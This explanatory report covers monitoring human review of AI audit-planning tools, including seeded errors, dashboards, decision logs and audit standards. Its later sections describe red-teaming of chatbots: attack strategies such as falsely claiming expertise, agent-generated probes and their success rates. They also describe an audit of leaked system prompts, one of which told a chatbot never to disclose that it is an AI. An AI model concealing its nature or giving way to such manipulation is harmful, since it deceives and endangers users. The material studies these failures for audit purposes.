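Few audit teams can reach 170 seeds per reviewer. The payments tool produces 585 flags a month, so seeding at 3% adds about 18 seeds and six hours of review. Each of three reviewers would see six seeds a month and need more than two years to reach 170. The office can judge the team's combined catch rate within a few months, but it should not use catch rates to rank individuals. For the 40 departments near the cut-off of an annual plan, even a team score would take years, unless reviewers also practise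 on old cases.

Regular seeds also make errors less rare, which helps because people are more likely to miss things they rarely encounter. The drawback is that the catch rate is measured on reviewers who expect seeds, so it may overstate how alert they would be without them.

### Keeping seeded errors out of the audit file

A seeded error that gets into the real plan would be worse than having no seeds. Airports deal with this risk as soon as an officer presses the button. The machine immediately shows whether the threat was a projection, and if it was, the officer must examine the same bag again without it.

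An audit office can follow the same principle in four steps:

1. The monitoring team places the seed in a copy of the output that only the review screen displays. The data, the scores and the draft plan stay as they were.
2. When the reviewer signs a decision, whether right or wrong, the screen reveals the seed. It does so before the reviewer can write to the department or pass the case on.
3. The screen shows the genuine output and asks for a new decision. Only this decision enters the audit file, while the response to the seed goes into a separate test log.
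4. Before the plan moves on, the software checks that it has withdrawn every seed and that each output matches the original. The digital fingerprint that ties an approval to one exact action can do this too. Any mismatch stops the work.

The reviewer's second look is not entirely fresh, so a colleague should make the real decision when the stakes are high. The office shouldn't use seeds in urgent cases.

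Like the airport officers, reviewers should know that seeding happens but not where. The seeds also have to be realistic, because a reviewer who learns to recognise fakes will score well without getting better at finding genuine errors. Buser and colleagues cite an earlier study in which officers thought about a third of the projected images looked unnatural.

### Displays that lead from a total to its evidence

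A user who sees "recall 90%" should be able to click through to a list of the four missed payments, and from there to each invoice. Otherwise the user can't tell whether the four have something in common, such as the same supplier.

Mohinta and Cardona (2026), in *Spatial Action Review*, built a dashboard of this kind for another field, the analysis of electron microscope images. An AI model answers a question about an image and also marks points on the mitochondria, which supply a cell with energy. A scientist reads the answer, but the next program in the chain may use the points. In 27% of 541 image regions, the answer was correct but the points missed more than half of the mitochondria. They call these silent failures, because a person who checks only the answer sees nothing wrong.

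An audit tool can support a sound recommendation with a false reason. In the parks case, reviewers upheld the recommendation to audit, but one of the three reasons behind it was false. A dashboard that counted only final recommendations would have recorded a complete success. A better dashboard would record whether each recommendation was sound and, separately, whether any of its reasons was false, which gives four possible outcomes.

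The microscopy dashboard starts with totals, then shows where silent failures concentrate, with the number of records beside each rate. The user can open individual images and change the threshold for counting the points as reliable, which updates the totals. A supervisor then accepts the result, escalates it, holds it for a stricter test or flags the model for revision. The software stores the decision and the threshold used so that others can reconstruct how the decision was made.

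An adjustable threshold would be just as useful for the payments tool. Moving it from the looser setting to the stricter one would show 102 hours saved and ten more errors missed each month, which is easier to discuss than a cut-off score. But users should be able to try out a threshold without changing the live tool, and any live change should need approval. Otherwise somebody can adjust the setting until the precision looks good.

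Following a total to its source is harder when the evidence is scattered. Capozzi and Helbing (2026), in *Agentic Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Auditable Commercial Registry Analysis*, linked seven years of Swiss company notices into a network that an AI agent can search. Their dashboard displays a company's history, its connections, the notices behind each answer and the steps the agent took. An audit office could use a similar system to check whether two rival bidders share a director. On a 60-question test, the system averaged 0.83 out of 1 for correctness, compared with 0.26 for the best conventional search. It still gives enough wrong answers that users need to check them against the notices.

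### How dashboards fail

People stop questioning an indicator that is always green, and a team average can stay green when one reviewer does badly. If five reviewers each get 40 seeded errors and catch 38, 38, 37, 37 and 20, the team's rate is 85%. That passes an 80% minimum, although one reviewer misses half the errors. CPIA makes a similar point about audit firms in a comment on the FRC's 2026 results, saying that a strong firm-wide average doesn't show that a particular team has the capacity and expertise for an audit. The FRC warns that no single indicator is sufficient. Its examples of good practice on firms' culture include dashboards that compare operational figures with staff surveys and other evidence.

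A light may also stay green because no data arrived. If the random checks stopped in March, the dashboard should show grey from April, not the last good result. Twice a year, someone outside the team can deliberately introduce a fault, such as a month of missing tender records, and see whether anyone responds.

Once a measure becomes a target, reviewers can meet it without reviewing any better. A minimum review time encourages them to leave the screen open while they do something else, and a target for overrides encourages trivial changes. If a bonus depends on seeded errors caught, reviewer A can raise the rate from 70% to 90% just by adopting B's threshold, but would also make three times as many false rejections. Basing the bonus on d′ would prevent this, but reviewers would still have an incentive to spot the seeded errors and review everything else less carefully. Some airports reward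 or penalise officers for their scores, but an audit office with far fewer seeded errors per person would mostly be rewarding luck.

A less obvious problem is that results can arrive late. A plan approved in January may not produce its last finding until the following winter. According to The Accountant, the FRC found that the largest firms mostly monitored their audit quality indicators after audits had finished, and it asked for indicators that allow earlier intervention. Seeded errors, missing data and unopened evidence, by contrast, become visible within days.

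For slower measures, the dashboard should group results by the date of the decision and show how many audits are still open. Suppose eight of 20 audits have finished by September and two of them produced a serious finding, a rate of 25%. Simple audits tend to finish first. If seven of the other 12 later produce a serious finding, the true rate is 45%, and a manager who lowered the tool's scores in September would have made the tool worse.

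A dashboard can also become a way to watch staff. Reviewers who think managers count every minute may avoid the slow, awkward cases where their judgement is most valuable. The office needs times and decisions, but it does not need keystrokes or screen recordings. Reviewers should see their own results first and be able to challenge them, for instance when a "missed" seed was ambiguous. In the European Union, airport officers who score below a set level must have extra training. Training is also the right response when an audit reviewer scores low, because it does little harm if the score was bad luck.

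### Alarm levels and the action each one triggers

If ten independent measures each have a 5% chance of a false alarm in a given month, at least one will go off in 40% of months, and people will learn to ignore the alarms. Requiring the same measure to cross its limit two months in a row cuts this to about 2.5%, if the months are also independent. The delay is acceptable for slow changes, but a seed left in the file should raise an alarm immediately.

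The following levels would suit the examples here as starting points. An office should adjust them once it has a year of its own data.

| Measure | Alarm level | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 10 percentage points below the approved plan | The planner reruns the plan and submits the changes for approval |
| Forecast hours | Above 105% of the hours available | The head of audit drops or shortens an audit, or finds more hours |
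| Precision | A third below the level in testing, two months running | The tool's owner examines the false flags and proposes a new threshold |
| Missed problems | Any missed payment above €50,000, or estimated recall below 80% | Auditors search for similar payments and double the random sample |
| Calibration | Serious findings outside the 95% range | The modelling team recalibrates the probabilities, and the planner reruns the plan |
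| Drift in the data | Index above 0.1; above 0.25 | Someone traces the cause; the office stops using new scores until it has retested the tool |
| Changed answers on old cases | More than normal variation between runs | The office returns to the previous version until it can explain the change |
| Override rate | Below 2%, or double the usual rate | A senior auditor rereads 20 decisions before drawing any conclusion |
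| Review time | More than 20% of reviews under two minutes | The manager checks workloads and the screen before speaking to reviewers |
| Seeded errors caught | The whole 95% interval lies below 80% | The team gets training, and a second person reviews high-stakes cases |
| False rejections | Above 20% of known correct outputs | The team discusses the rejected cases and improves the evidence on screen |
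| Seeds not withdrawn | One | The software blocks the plan until someone has removed the seed |

The alarm level for seeded errors takes the sample size into account. A team that catches 28 of 40, or 70%, does not trigger the alarm, because the interval reaches 82%. If the team later has caught 56 of 80, the rate is still 70%, but the interval now runs from 59% to 79% and the alarm goes off.

Each alarm needs a named person and a deadline, and the dashboard should keep the alarm open until that person records what they found. An alarm can also start a formal retest of the tool.

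## Recording decisions and meeting audit standards

A dashboard can only count what the log records. The log must include the tool's version for anyone to tell whether an update caused a rise in false flags, and the reviewer's reason for anyone to check whether it was true. Inspectors, courts and the people an office audits may also want to know why the office made a particular choice years earlier.

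### What each entry holds

For each decision, the log needs the data and tool version, the tool's recommendation, the evidence the reviewer saw, the reviewer's name, the decision, the reason and, later, the outcome. In the purchasing example, the entry for the parks department could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number and time | 0412; opened 14 January 2026 at 10:02, signed at 10:22 |
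| Data | Spending, tenders, contract extensions and complaints for 2023 to 2025, copied on 9 January; 118 tenders, matching the register; no data on how many companies were qualified to bid |
| Tool | Scoring model 3.2, with the weights approved on 5 January; language model version and instructions saved with the entry |
| Recommendation | Audit for 250 hours; score 71, rank 12 of 200 |
| Evidence shown | Saved copy of each screen and linked record; reviewer opened all three links |
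| Reviewer | A. Lind, senior auditor; no interest in the department or its suppliers |
| First judgement | Leave out; 5% to 15% chance of a serious finding; the spending freeze explains the cancellations |
| Claims checked | Nine cancellations: supported. Six reissued contracts to one company: supported. Bidders sharing an internet address: not supported, because 30 companies use that business centre. Without this claim: score 66, rank 16 |
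| Decision | Change: audit the six contracts only, for 150 hours |
| Reason | The freeze does not explain why one company won every reissued tender. It may be the only qualified bidder, so check that first |
| Outcome, added 9 October 2026 | Serious finding: three other companies were qualified, and the department had invited none of them; 162 hours used |

An auditor who has never met Lind should be able to load the saved data into version 3.2 and get 71, then remove the rejected claim and get 66. They should also be able to see the screens in the order Lind saw them and follow the reasoning from "leave out" to a shorter audit. This requires saved copies of the source records, because the parks department may correct its tender register in March, and a live link would then show the corrected register instead of the one Lind saw.

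The times in the entry show that the first judgement came before the score and the reason before the outcome. Without them, a reviewer could improve a weak reason after the fieldwork. The entry can't show how carefully Lind read the records, or whether she wrote down her real reason.

The office also has to record the departments it leaves out. The 40 departments near the cut-off each get a full entry. One shared entry can cover the other 160, listing their scores, the data and tool version, and who approved the cut-off.

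Software should fill in most of the fields. If reviewers of the payments tool spent five minutes typing up each of its 585 monthly flags, the record would take 49 hours a month. They should only have to write their judgement and the reason for it, which the software can't supply.

### What went wrong with the Post Office's Horizon records

The UK's Post Office scandal shows the harm that computer records can do when nobody checks them independently. From 1999, Fujitsu supplied Post Office branches with Horizon, a conventional, non-AI accounting system. Its faults created false shortfalls in branch accounts, and the Post Office demanded the money from its subpostmasters, the self-employed people who ran the branches. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters in cases that relied on Horizon data, about 700 of them prosecuted by the Post Office itself.

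The Post Office sent auditors to the branches to count the cash and stock and compare the total with the figure in Horizon. When that figure was wrong, an accurate count produced a false shortfall. An independent check would have compared Horizon's transactions with records from outside the system, such as a bank's record of a customer's deposit.

English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it was not. Subpostmasters could rarely produce such evidence, because Fujitsu and the Post Office held the technical records. Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, rang helplines 91 times about shortfalls he could not explain. The Post Office sued him for about £25,000 and won, and its legal costs of £321,000 left him bankrupt.

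The High Court found in *Bates v Post Office* (2019) that Horizon's faults had caused false shortfalls. It also found that Fujitsu's staff could change branch accounts remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge, sometimes in a way that made the subpostmaster appear responsible. For years, Fujitsu's log of staff with special access recorded when they logged on and off, but not what they did in between. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in 2024.

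An audit office can make changes to its own log visible with the same kind of digital fingerprint that ties an approval to one exact action. The software links the entries by calculating each one's fingerprint from its contents and the fingerprint of the entry before it:

fingerprint of entry *n* = *H*(entry *n*, fingerprint of entry *n* − 1)

Here *H* is a function whose result changes completely if even one character of its input changes. If someone changes the parks department's rank from 12 to 45 in entry 412, the fingerprint of that entry no longer matches, and neither does any later one. An administrator with full access could recalculate the whole chain, so the office should send the latest fingerprint every week to someone outside its control. Genuine corrections go into a new entry that records who made the correction, when and why, and the old entry stays.

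A chain of this kind would have preserved Horizon's false shortfalls, so it would not have been enough to protect the subpostmasters. The office also needs to test the tool's inputs against an independent source. For example, it could compare the purchasing records of 20 departments a year with payments on their bank statements. This might have exposed the roads department's contract extensions before anyone complained, since the contractor's payments continued without a new tender.

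### What audit standards and guidance require

The binding audit standards that apply to AI tools were mostly not written for them, and the detailed advice on AI is mostly voluntary. CalCPA's *AI standard setting regulation in audit part 1* describes this situation in the United States, where existing standards still largely govern AI tools.

For internal auditors, the main rule on planning is Standard 9.4 of the Institute of Internal Auditors' Global Internal Audit Standards, which took effect in January 2025. The head of internal audit must base the plan on a documented assessment of the organisation's strategies, objectives and risks, with input from the board and senior management. A tool's ranking alone is therefore not enough. The board must approve the plan, and the head of internal audit must discuss with the board why any high-risk area has no assurance audit. Planning software can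 provide much of the material for that discussion by listing the high-risk units it leaves out and the reasons.

External auditors follow International Standard on Auditing 230, or a national version of it. An experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit must be able to understand from the file what work the team did, what it found and how it reached its important judgements. The file must also show who did the work, who reviewed it and when. These requirements also apply to work done with an AI tool.

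### The Dutch building blocks

The Dutch financial markets regulator, the AFM, gives the most detailed account of what this means for software. Its *12 Building blocks for controlled use of auditing tools* (2025) draws on visits to 13 audit firms, two of them licensed to audit listed companies and other public-interest entities. The regulator examined each firm's quality controls and the use of tools in two audit files, and spoke to the suppliers of eight tools. The first nine building blocks apply to every tool, and the last three only to AI.

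| Area | Building blocks |
|---|---|
| Risk management | 1. Information security; 2. a formal policy on tools; 3. monitoring of their effect on audit quality |
| Input data | 4. Checks on the client's IT controls; 5. relevant and reliable data; 6. a consistent, documented route from the client's system into the tool |
| Use of the tool | 7. Knowledge and skills; 8. a defined place in the audit plan; 9. follow-up of results |
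| AI | 10. Safe and controlled use; 11. results that others can verify or replicate; 12. final responsibility with the external auditor |

The sixth block affects the log most directly. Auditors can lose records when they extract data from the client's system, convert them to another format or load them into the tool. The AFM saw auditors compare row counts and control totals before and after these steps. The sample entry includes a similar check, that the 118 tenders match the register. In good files, auditors also recorded the tool's settings, assumptions and version for results that served as audit evidence.

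A language model may not give the same answer twice, so exact replication is often impossible. The eleventh block allows firms to make the result verifiable instead, for example by showing the relevant passage from the source document next to the tool's answer. A tool that shows no source for its answer fails this test, because the auditor has no basis for taking responsibility for the answer.

The AFM found weaknesses in most of these areas. Nearly all the firms had problems with information security. Some auditors fed data into a tool even though a colleague had reported weak controls in the system that produced the data. At several firms, a tool compared movements of goods with bank payments and flagged differences above the limit the auditors had set, but the auditors did not investigate all the material differences. Like the FRC in the UK, the AFM found little systematic monitoring of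 the tools' effects. Firms had actual usage data for only 20% of their tools and relied on estimates for 74%.

Nearly all the firms used generative AI to some extent, but the files did not always show where. A reviewer who doesn't know that a language model wrote a risk assessment can't give it the extra scrutiny it may need. The AFM did not choose the firms at random and rarely says how many had a given problem, so its findings are a better guide to which problems can occur than to how common they are.

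The regulator praises tools that require auditors to confirm they have checked the output before continuing. Since a confirmation doesn't prove that they checked it, the log should also record which sources they opened.

### Guidance from standard-setters and professional bodies

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes the international standards, published the first of four guides on AI-enabled tools on 11 November 2026. According to IAASB's *Technology Quality Management Guide Series*, Guide 1 covers what such a tool is, its life cycle, the duties of firms and audit teams, and how to assess the risks to quality. The board expects to publish the guide on use and oversight during an audit, which matters most to reviewers, in April or May 2027, and the one on monitoring in July or August. Firms need that detail, since participants at the roundtables behind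 the project named documentation and the supervision and review of AI-assisted work among the practical difficulties (IAASB, *Technology Quality Management Roundtables Feedback*, 2026).

The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA) published a practice aid in October 2026. One part covers clients that use AI in their financial reporting, and the other covers auditors who use it. According to *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors* (Bacudo, 2026), the partner in charge should understand the team's AI tools, confirm that the firm has approved them and make sure that staff use them correctly. An audit team can record the partner's understanding and the firm's approval in a few lines if the firm keeps a central list of approved tools and versions. The AICPA plans to add more on evaluating audit evidence when a client uses AI.

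In the UK, the FRC published documentation guidance in June 2025, with a worked example of an AI tool that helps auditors select journal entries for testing. The FRC's *AI in Audit* explains that documenting how a firm developed and governs a tool is more important when the model is opaque or keeps learning. The FRC also warns against documenting too much. If auditors check every output against its source, the file needs less explanation of the model, because the evidence no longer depends on it. A score used to decide which departments auditors won't visit needs more explanation, because no later check will catch a mistake.

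The FRC's guidance of November 2026 addresses auditors' independence when they share useful findings from their tools with clients, such as a weakness in purchasing. Umesh reports that the risk to independence is greater when the work behind the finding is not part of the audit, and that the guidance also covers giving clients access to the technology itself. If a client uses the auditor's risk scores in its own controls, the auditor may later have to judge controls that depend on the auditor's own work. The client may also learn which transactions the auditor is unlikely to test. Wraight (2026), in *FRC sets out independence risks when auditors share AI-derived insights*, notes that the guidance does not ban AI, but Hodge (2026), in *UK regulator warns audit firms over independence risks of hyping AI insights*, reports that it warns firms against overhyping their technology to sell extra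 services. An external auditor's log should therefore record which scores the team shared, with whom and why.

| Document | Binding? | What to keep on file |
|---|---|---|
| Institute of Internal Auditors, Standard 9.4 | Yes, for internal audit functions that must follow the standards or claim to | The risk assessment behind the plan; reasons for leaving out high-risk areas; board approval |
| International Standard on Auditing 230 | Yes, where a country has adopted it | Work done, results, important judgements, names and dates |
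| AFM's building blocks | No, but the Dutch auditing standards behind them are | The data's route into the tool; settings and version; where the team used AI |
| IAASB's Guide 1 | No | The firm's assessment of the tool's risks to quality |
| AICPA practice aid | No | The firm's approval of the tool and the partner's understanding of it |
| FRC documentation guidance, 2025 | No, but UK auditing and quality standards are | An explanation of the tool, in proportion to how much the audit relies on it |
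| FRC independence guidance, 2026 | No, but the Ethical Standard it helps auditors apply is | Results shared with the client, and the assessment of threats to independence |

A firm can't safely ignore the voluntary documents, because the AFM plans to pay more attention to controlled use of tools in future reviews, and an inspector who finds a poor file can cite the binding standard behind the advice. The FRC published two papers on quality management in December 2026. *FRC issues guidance on audit quality management systems* (Umesh, 2026) reports that one of them includes examples of evidence that a firm has carried out its monitoring. Dated alarms, with a named person's findings, would be a natural source of such evidence.

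### When the EU AI Act applies

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which is binding law, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

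These articles don't cover most audit-planning tools, because the Act's list of high-risk uses does not include ranking journal entries, suppliers or government departments. A simple weighted checklist with rules written entirely by people will generally not count as an AI system.

Tools that score individuals are more likely to be high-risk under the Act. A benefits agency's tool for choosing whose payments to review, and possibly reduce or reclaim, is probably high-risk. So is an internal audit tool that evaluates employees' performance or behaviour, and an AI dashboard that rates the reviewers could be too. The Act exempts some tools that only do preparatory work, but not if they profile people. Under the Act's introductory text, tax authorities' systems for administrative proceedings should not count as law enforcement systems, but a tool for criminal tax investigations could still be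 high-risk.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. An office buying a tool should plan for December 2027 and confirm the date in the current legal text before signing.

The Act requires a high-risk system's automatic logs to be kept for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. Six months is too short for audit planning. The outcome of the parks audit arrived almost nine months after the decision, so an office that kept its log for only six months would have had no entry to compare it with.

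### Responsibility without control

Lind's signature makes her answerable for a decision she only partly controlled. She did not choose the data, and she can't see inside the model. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame when a system fails, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. The subpostmasters were in a similar position. Horizon had no button for disputing a shortfall, and they had to settle their accounts, at least on paper, before starting the next trading period.

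Legal responsibility is unlikely to shift from the auditor to the software company. The law firm DAC Beachcroft expects courts to ask whether the auditor used the AI appropriately and suppliers to exclude liability in their contracts, although no case has yet tested this. Professional bodies agree that the auditor is responsible. Jennifer Burns, the AICPA's chief auditor, told Bacudo that "the auditor remains responsible for the audit and the audit opinion". This protects the public because a firm can't blame its software for a bad audit. It is harder to justify when the firm passes the responsibility down to an employee who had no real chance to find the error.

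A reviewer who signs a decision needs the authority, time and competence to make it, and an office can check all three. A reviewer has authority if choosing "hold" stops the plan without a manager's consent. A manager who overrules the hold should sign the entry and take over responsibility for it. Reviewing 40 departments at 20 minutes each takes more than 13 hours. A reviewer who gets four hours has six minutes per department, which is only enough to check the tool's reasons, so the log should record the time the office allowed as well as the time the reviewer took. A competent reviewer could assess the department without the tool and knows where the tool has failed before.

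Even a reviewer with all three can't find every error. For example, an IRS examiner reading one return at a time could not have seen the racial disparity in tax audits. In a 2022 study of 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, Ben Green argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect, and that requiring it can make a faulty tool look acceptable. Green proposed that before agencies adopt an algorithm, they justify using one at all and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works.

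An office can apply this by dividing responsibility according to what each person can check. One person signs for the list of data sources, another for the tool's tests and monitoring, and the reviewer for the judgement on each department. If the roads department's contract extensions are missing from the data, the office can see from the log that they never appeared on the reviewer's screen, and can identify who approved the list of sources. The head of the office remains responsible for the whole plan, including the decision to use the tool.

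## Planning audits of AI systems

An office that is accountable for its planning tool may want auditors to examine the tool itself, which then becomes an auditable unit like any department. Unlike with tenders, nobody can list an AI system's possible failures in advance. An auditor could have read all sixty of the roads department's tenders, but a chatbot accepts any message. Even with a vocabulary of 1,000 words, there are 10⁶⁰ possible sequences of 20 words. Most are nonsense, but there are still far more sensible ones than anyone could test. The same reply can also be harmless for one person and dangerous for another. For example, advice on herbal supplements is riskier for someone who can no longer afford their medicine.

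An auditor of an AI system can create new evidence rather than relying only on past records, as in an audit of last year's payments. For example, the auditor can send a chatbot a test message, or probe, then change one word and send it again. If 300 probes drawn at random from ordinary customers' messages produce no failure, the failure rate for such messages is below 1%, with 95% confidence. That figure doesn't cover messages from people trying to make the system fail, so auditors also deliberately provoke failures, which is called red-teaming.

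AI agents can now write the probes with almost no human effort, but people still have to judge the replies. At two minutes each, 1,000 replies would take one person about 33 hours.

### Two earlier tools

An early tool, AdaTest, used a language model to propose tests similar to those an auditor had already saved. Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) extended it into AdaTest++ in *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs*. The new version let auditors request tests on a subject they described in plain words, such as news about female priests, and see their passed and failed tests in a tree of topics. Six experienced researchers tried a prototype, and their strategies became templates for less experienced users.

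Six employees of a technology company each spent 30 minutes looking for errors, either in a program that rates the sentiment of a text or in a question-answering bot, with help from a model that wrote tests. They found about 0.8 failures a minute. For example, the program rated "He was born into a poor family" as negative. The model had written the tests behind 80% of the failures found in the sentiment program and 64% of those found in the bot. Nobody worked without the model, so the study can't show how many failures people would have found alone. Two people showed confirmation bias. They suspected that the bot was bad at arithmetic and didn't save the sums it got right, so their records could not show how often it failed.

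In *WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 45 students looked for harmful stereotypes in an image generator's output. They could compare the results of two prompts side by side, study examples from expert audits, see which topics other students had neglected and discuss one another's reports. One student saw nothing wrong with the images of "Pakistani people" until comparing them with the images of "Indian people", which were of much better quality. Students compared prompts in this way in 74% of the 164 reports.

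Deng and colleagues left AI features out because earlier studies had pointed to the limits and risks of using generative AI for auditing. They still saw a possible use for AI suggestions, because examples from people also had drawbacks. Students who viewed more examples reported more harms for each prompt they tried, but those who viewed many often submitted close variations on them. Race and gender made up 69% of the tags for affected groups, even though the screen pointed students to neglected topics.

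### The Human-Agent Audit Collaboration workflow

In September 2026, *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* added AI agents to a version of the WeAudit process. Four of the WeAudit researchers took part. The team held 15 sessions with three industry practitioners to decide which steps to assign to an agent, a person, or both. The resulting Human-Agent Audit Collaboration (HAAC) workflow has three phases and four agents.

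| Phase | Step | Agent's part | Person's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Explore | Scenario Generator proposes probes | Auditor uses, edits or ignores them |
| Investigate | Inspect | None | Auditor reads the reply and decides what to do next |
| Deliberate | Reflect | Detector flags possible failures | Auditor confirms or dismisses them |
| Deliberate | Report | Report Generator writes a draft | Auditor edits and submits it |
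| Interpret | Synthesise | Synthesizer groups the finished reports | None |
| Interpret | Review | None | Practitioners decide which findings matter |

The researchers tested the workflow on a shopping chatbot. An auditor chooses a type of shopper, a product and the failures to look for. The Scenario Generator then proposes three probes, each with a strategy and a reason. In one example, a shopper asks which supplements could replace a mother's unaffordable medication. When the auditor ends the conversation, the Detector reads it all and names the main type of failure, where it occurred and how serious it is. The Report Generator then drafts three or four sentences.

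The researchers sorted probes by eight types of failure, such as invented facts or ignoring a budget, and by 11 attack strategies, such as falsely claiming to be a chemist. With 35 product categories, there are 8 × 11 × 35 = 3,080 combinations. A planner could treat these as a rough audit universe, although it includes only types of failure that someone has already thought of. The 558 probes could have covered at most 18% of the combinations.

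### What changed when auditors had AI help

The auditors were 71 students in one course at a US university, and most had no red-teaming experience. In February 2026, each spent 12 minutes auditing the chatbot with the first three agents and 12 minutes without them. About half used the agents in the first session.

| Measure | Without AI help | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Probes sent | 248 | 310 |
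| Successful probes | 11 (4.4%) | 51 (16.5%) |
| Average success rate per auditor | 4.0% | 14.2% |
| Attack strategies tried per auditor | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Product categories tried per auditor | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Combinations tried per auditor | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| Failure types targeted per auditor | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Replies rated high or critical | 14% | 43% |
| Median length of report | 16 words | 52 words |

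With AI help, 30 auditors had a higher success rate and six had a lower one. The other 35 had no success with or without it. A probe counted as successful if the auditor judged it so in their written conclusion, and no independent expert checked. The Detector may therefore have led auditors to call a reply a failure that they would otherwise have let pass. Experts could rejudge all the replies, without knowing which came from the assisted session, to distinguish the effect of better probes from that of stricter judging.

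AI help led individual auditors to explore more widely. The increases in strategies, product categories and combinations were statistically significant, but the small increase in failure types was not. Part of the wider exploration may reflect more attempts, since auditors sent 25% more probes and tried 32% more strategies with AI help. As a group, they had already tried every strategy and targeted every failure type without the agents, so AI help mainly spread the rarer strategies among more people. These figures measure what auditors looked for, so they can't show whether the failures they found were more varied.

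In a survey afterwards, 24 auditors said the Scenario Generator helped them consider attacks they might not have imagined, but six said they felt anchored by its suggestions and, for instance, wrote their own probes in a similar style. The generator's probes succeeded 19.1% of the time, compared with 12.9% for auditors' own probes in the same session, a difference that could be due to chance. Without AI help, auditors' own probes succeeded 4.4% of the time. Auditors may have learned from the suggestions, but the Detector could also have changed how they judged the results.

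In the study, auditors changed little of the agents' output. The Detector flagged 275 of the 310 replies, and the auditor's category matched the Detector's for 264 of these. Auditors submitted 150 of 160 draft reports without edits. One said that with AI they "didn't spend much time actually thinking about it". Nobody established which outputs were mistakes, so the study can't show how often auditors corrected them.

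In their written conclusions, the auditors counted only 51 probes as successful, so at least 224 flagged replies came from attacks they judged to have failed. These figures are hard to reconcile, but auditors may have rejected many flags in their text while leaving the Detector's category in the form. If their conclusions were right, at most 19% of the flags were correct. Deliberately adding errors to the Detector's output and the draft reports would have settled the question.

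### From totals to conversations

The Synthesizer feeds a dashboard for the people responsible for the chatbot. They can view results by attack strategy, failure type or product category, and see how many probes tested each one. They can open a category to read the individual conversations and the auditors' reports, along with the Detector's assessment where it differs from the auditor's. The dashboard includes failed attacks, so users can see how often people tried something as well as how often it worked, and can recognize that a category with no failures in two probes is mostly untested.

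Four practitioners who worked at or with the same online marketplace tried the dashboard in interviews of about an hour. They all began with the overall pattern of failures but then set different priorities. One looked at the largest category first, another put severity before frequency, and a third started with privacy, fairness and policy problems because their team would escalate these no matter how rare they were. Ranking findings by a single score would hide these differences.

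The practitioners also wanted to replay successful attacks after the chatbot had been repaired. This requires recording the full sequence of messages and the versions of both the chatbot and the auditing agents, because a change to the Detector could also reduce the number of failures reported. One practitioner described the new job as managing "the red teaming agents".

After the student study, the researchers added longer conversations because some failures appear only after several messages. They haven't tested this version with the 71 auditors, and the workflow is still a research prototype.

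### Three rounds of review

HAAC leaves the verdict on each conversation to one auditor. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AISPA*, used more people and a stricter rule to audit system prompts, the instructions that a developer gives a chatbot before any user types a message. Unlike a chatbot's possible replies, these instructions have a fixed length, so reviewers can cover all of them. The researchers collected leaked or published prompts from 88 commercial products and reviewed them in three rounds:

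1. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, divides each prompt into short passages. It proposes which ones protect users and which work against them, under eight headings such as privacy and truthfulness.
2. Trained annotators compare each proposal with the text, reject those with too little support and add passages the model missed.
3. Three experts review what remains and settle disagreements. They label a passage problematic only if all three agree.

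The experts apply the stricter rule to problematic labels because a false one could unfairly damage a product's reputation, but this also makes them miss more real problems. If each expert independently recognised 90% of the real problems, all three would agree on only 73%, while at least two would agree on 97%. The experts met to discuss the cases, so the actual loss may be smaller.

The experts ended with 2,346 protective labels and 74 problematic ones. Of the 88 products, 34 had at least one problematic instruction. In one prompt, the chatbot was instructed never to say it was an AI. The experts set aside another 44 labels as borderline, including an instruction never to suggest ending a conversation.

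In a trial on 20 passages, the six annotators agreed closely (0.933 out of 1). In the main audit, however, each worked on different prompts and started from the model's proposals, so automation bias could have led them to overlook what the model missed. Having someone label a sample of prompts without seeing the proposals would measure this. Lin and colleagues also ranked companies, and Anthropic, which makes the model used in the first round, ranked highest. People reviewed the labels, but repeating the first round with another company's model would show whether the choice of model affected the ranking.

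### Internal audit at frontier AI companies

Companies that develop the most advanced AI models need to audit more than prompts and replies. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues proposed a way for such companies to set up an internal audit function. Their method is to list the controls that should stop the most serious harms, which avoids having to list every possible failure.

The auditors start with a register of risks rated by likelihood and impact. In the sample register, three risks tie at 15: a catastrophic cyberattack by an outsider using the model, theft of the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and help with building weapons of mass destruction. A safety test that misses a dangerous ability gets 10, and staff misuse of an unreleased model gets 8. Because of the ties, planners also need the trend, which is rising for the cyberattack and weapons risks but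 steady for theft.

To build the audit universe, auditors trace the ways each harm could happen, step by step. Each point where a control could stop the harm is a candidate auditable unit. The proposal gives five examples for the cyberattack, three of which appear in its sample plan.

| Auditable unit | Level | Place in the sample plan |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous cyber abilities | Model | First quarter, 100 days |
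| Filters that block harmful output | Model | Second quarter, 100 days |
| Response to incidents | System | Third quarter, 80 days |
| Monitoring after release | System | Not included |
| Decisions to release a model | Governance | Not included |

Audits of the model give the most direct evidence of danger, but they have to keep up with new releases. One auditor would need 20 working weeks for the first audit, longer than the usual gap of about 110 days between major models, so the company would have to assign several people. Governance audits cost less, but they can miss technical failures when a company's written procedures are good. The credit agency Equifax had policies for handling security incidents before its 2017 data breach, but had not fixed a known weakness. Gomez and colleagues therefore recommend combining the levels of audit and updating the annual plan periodically.

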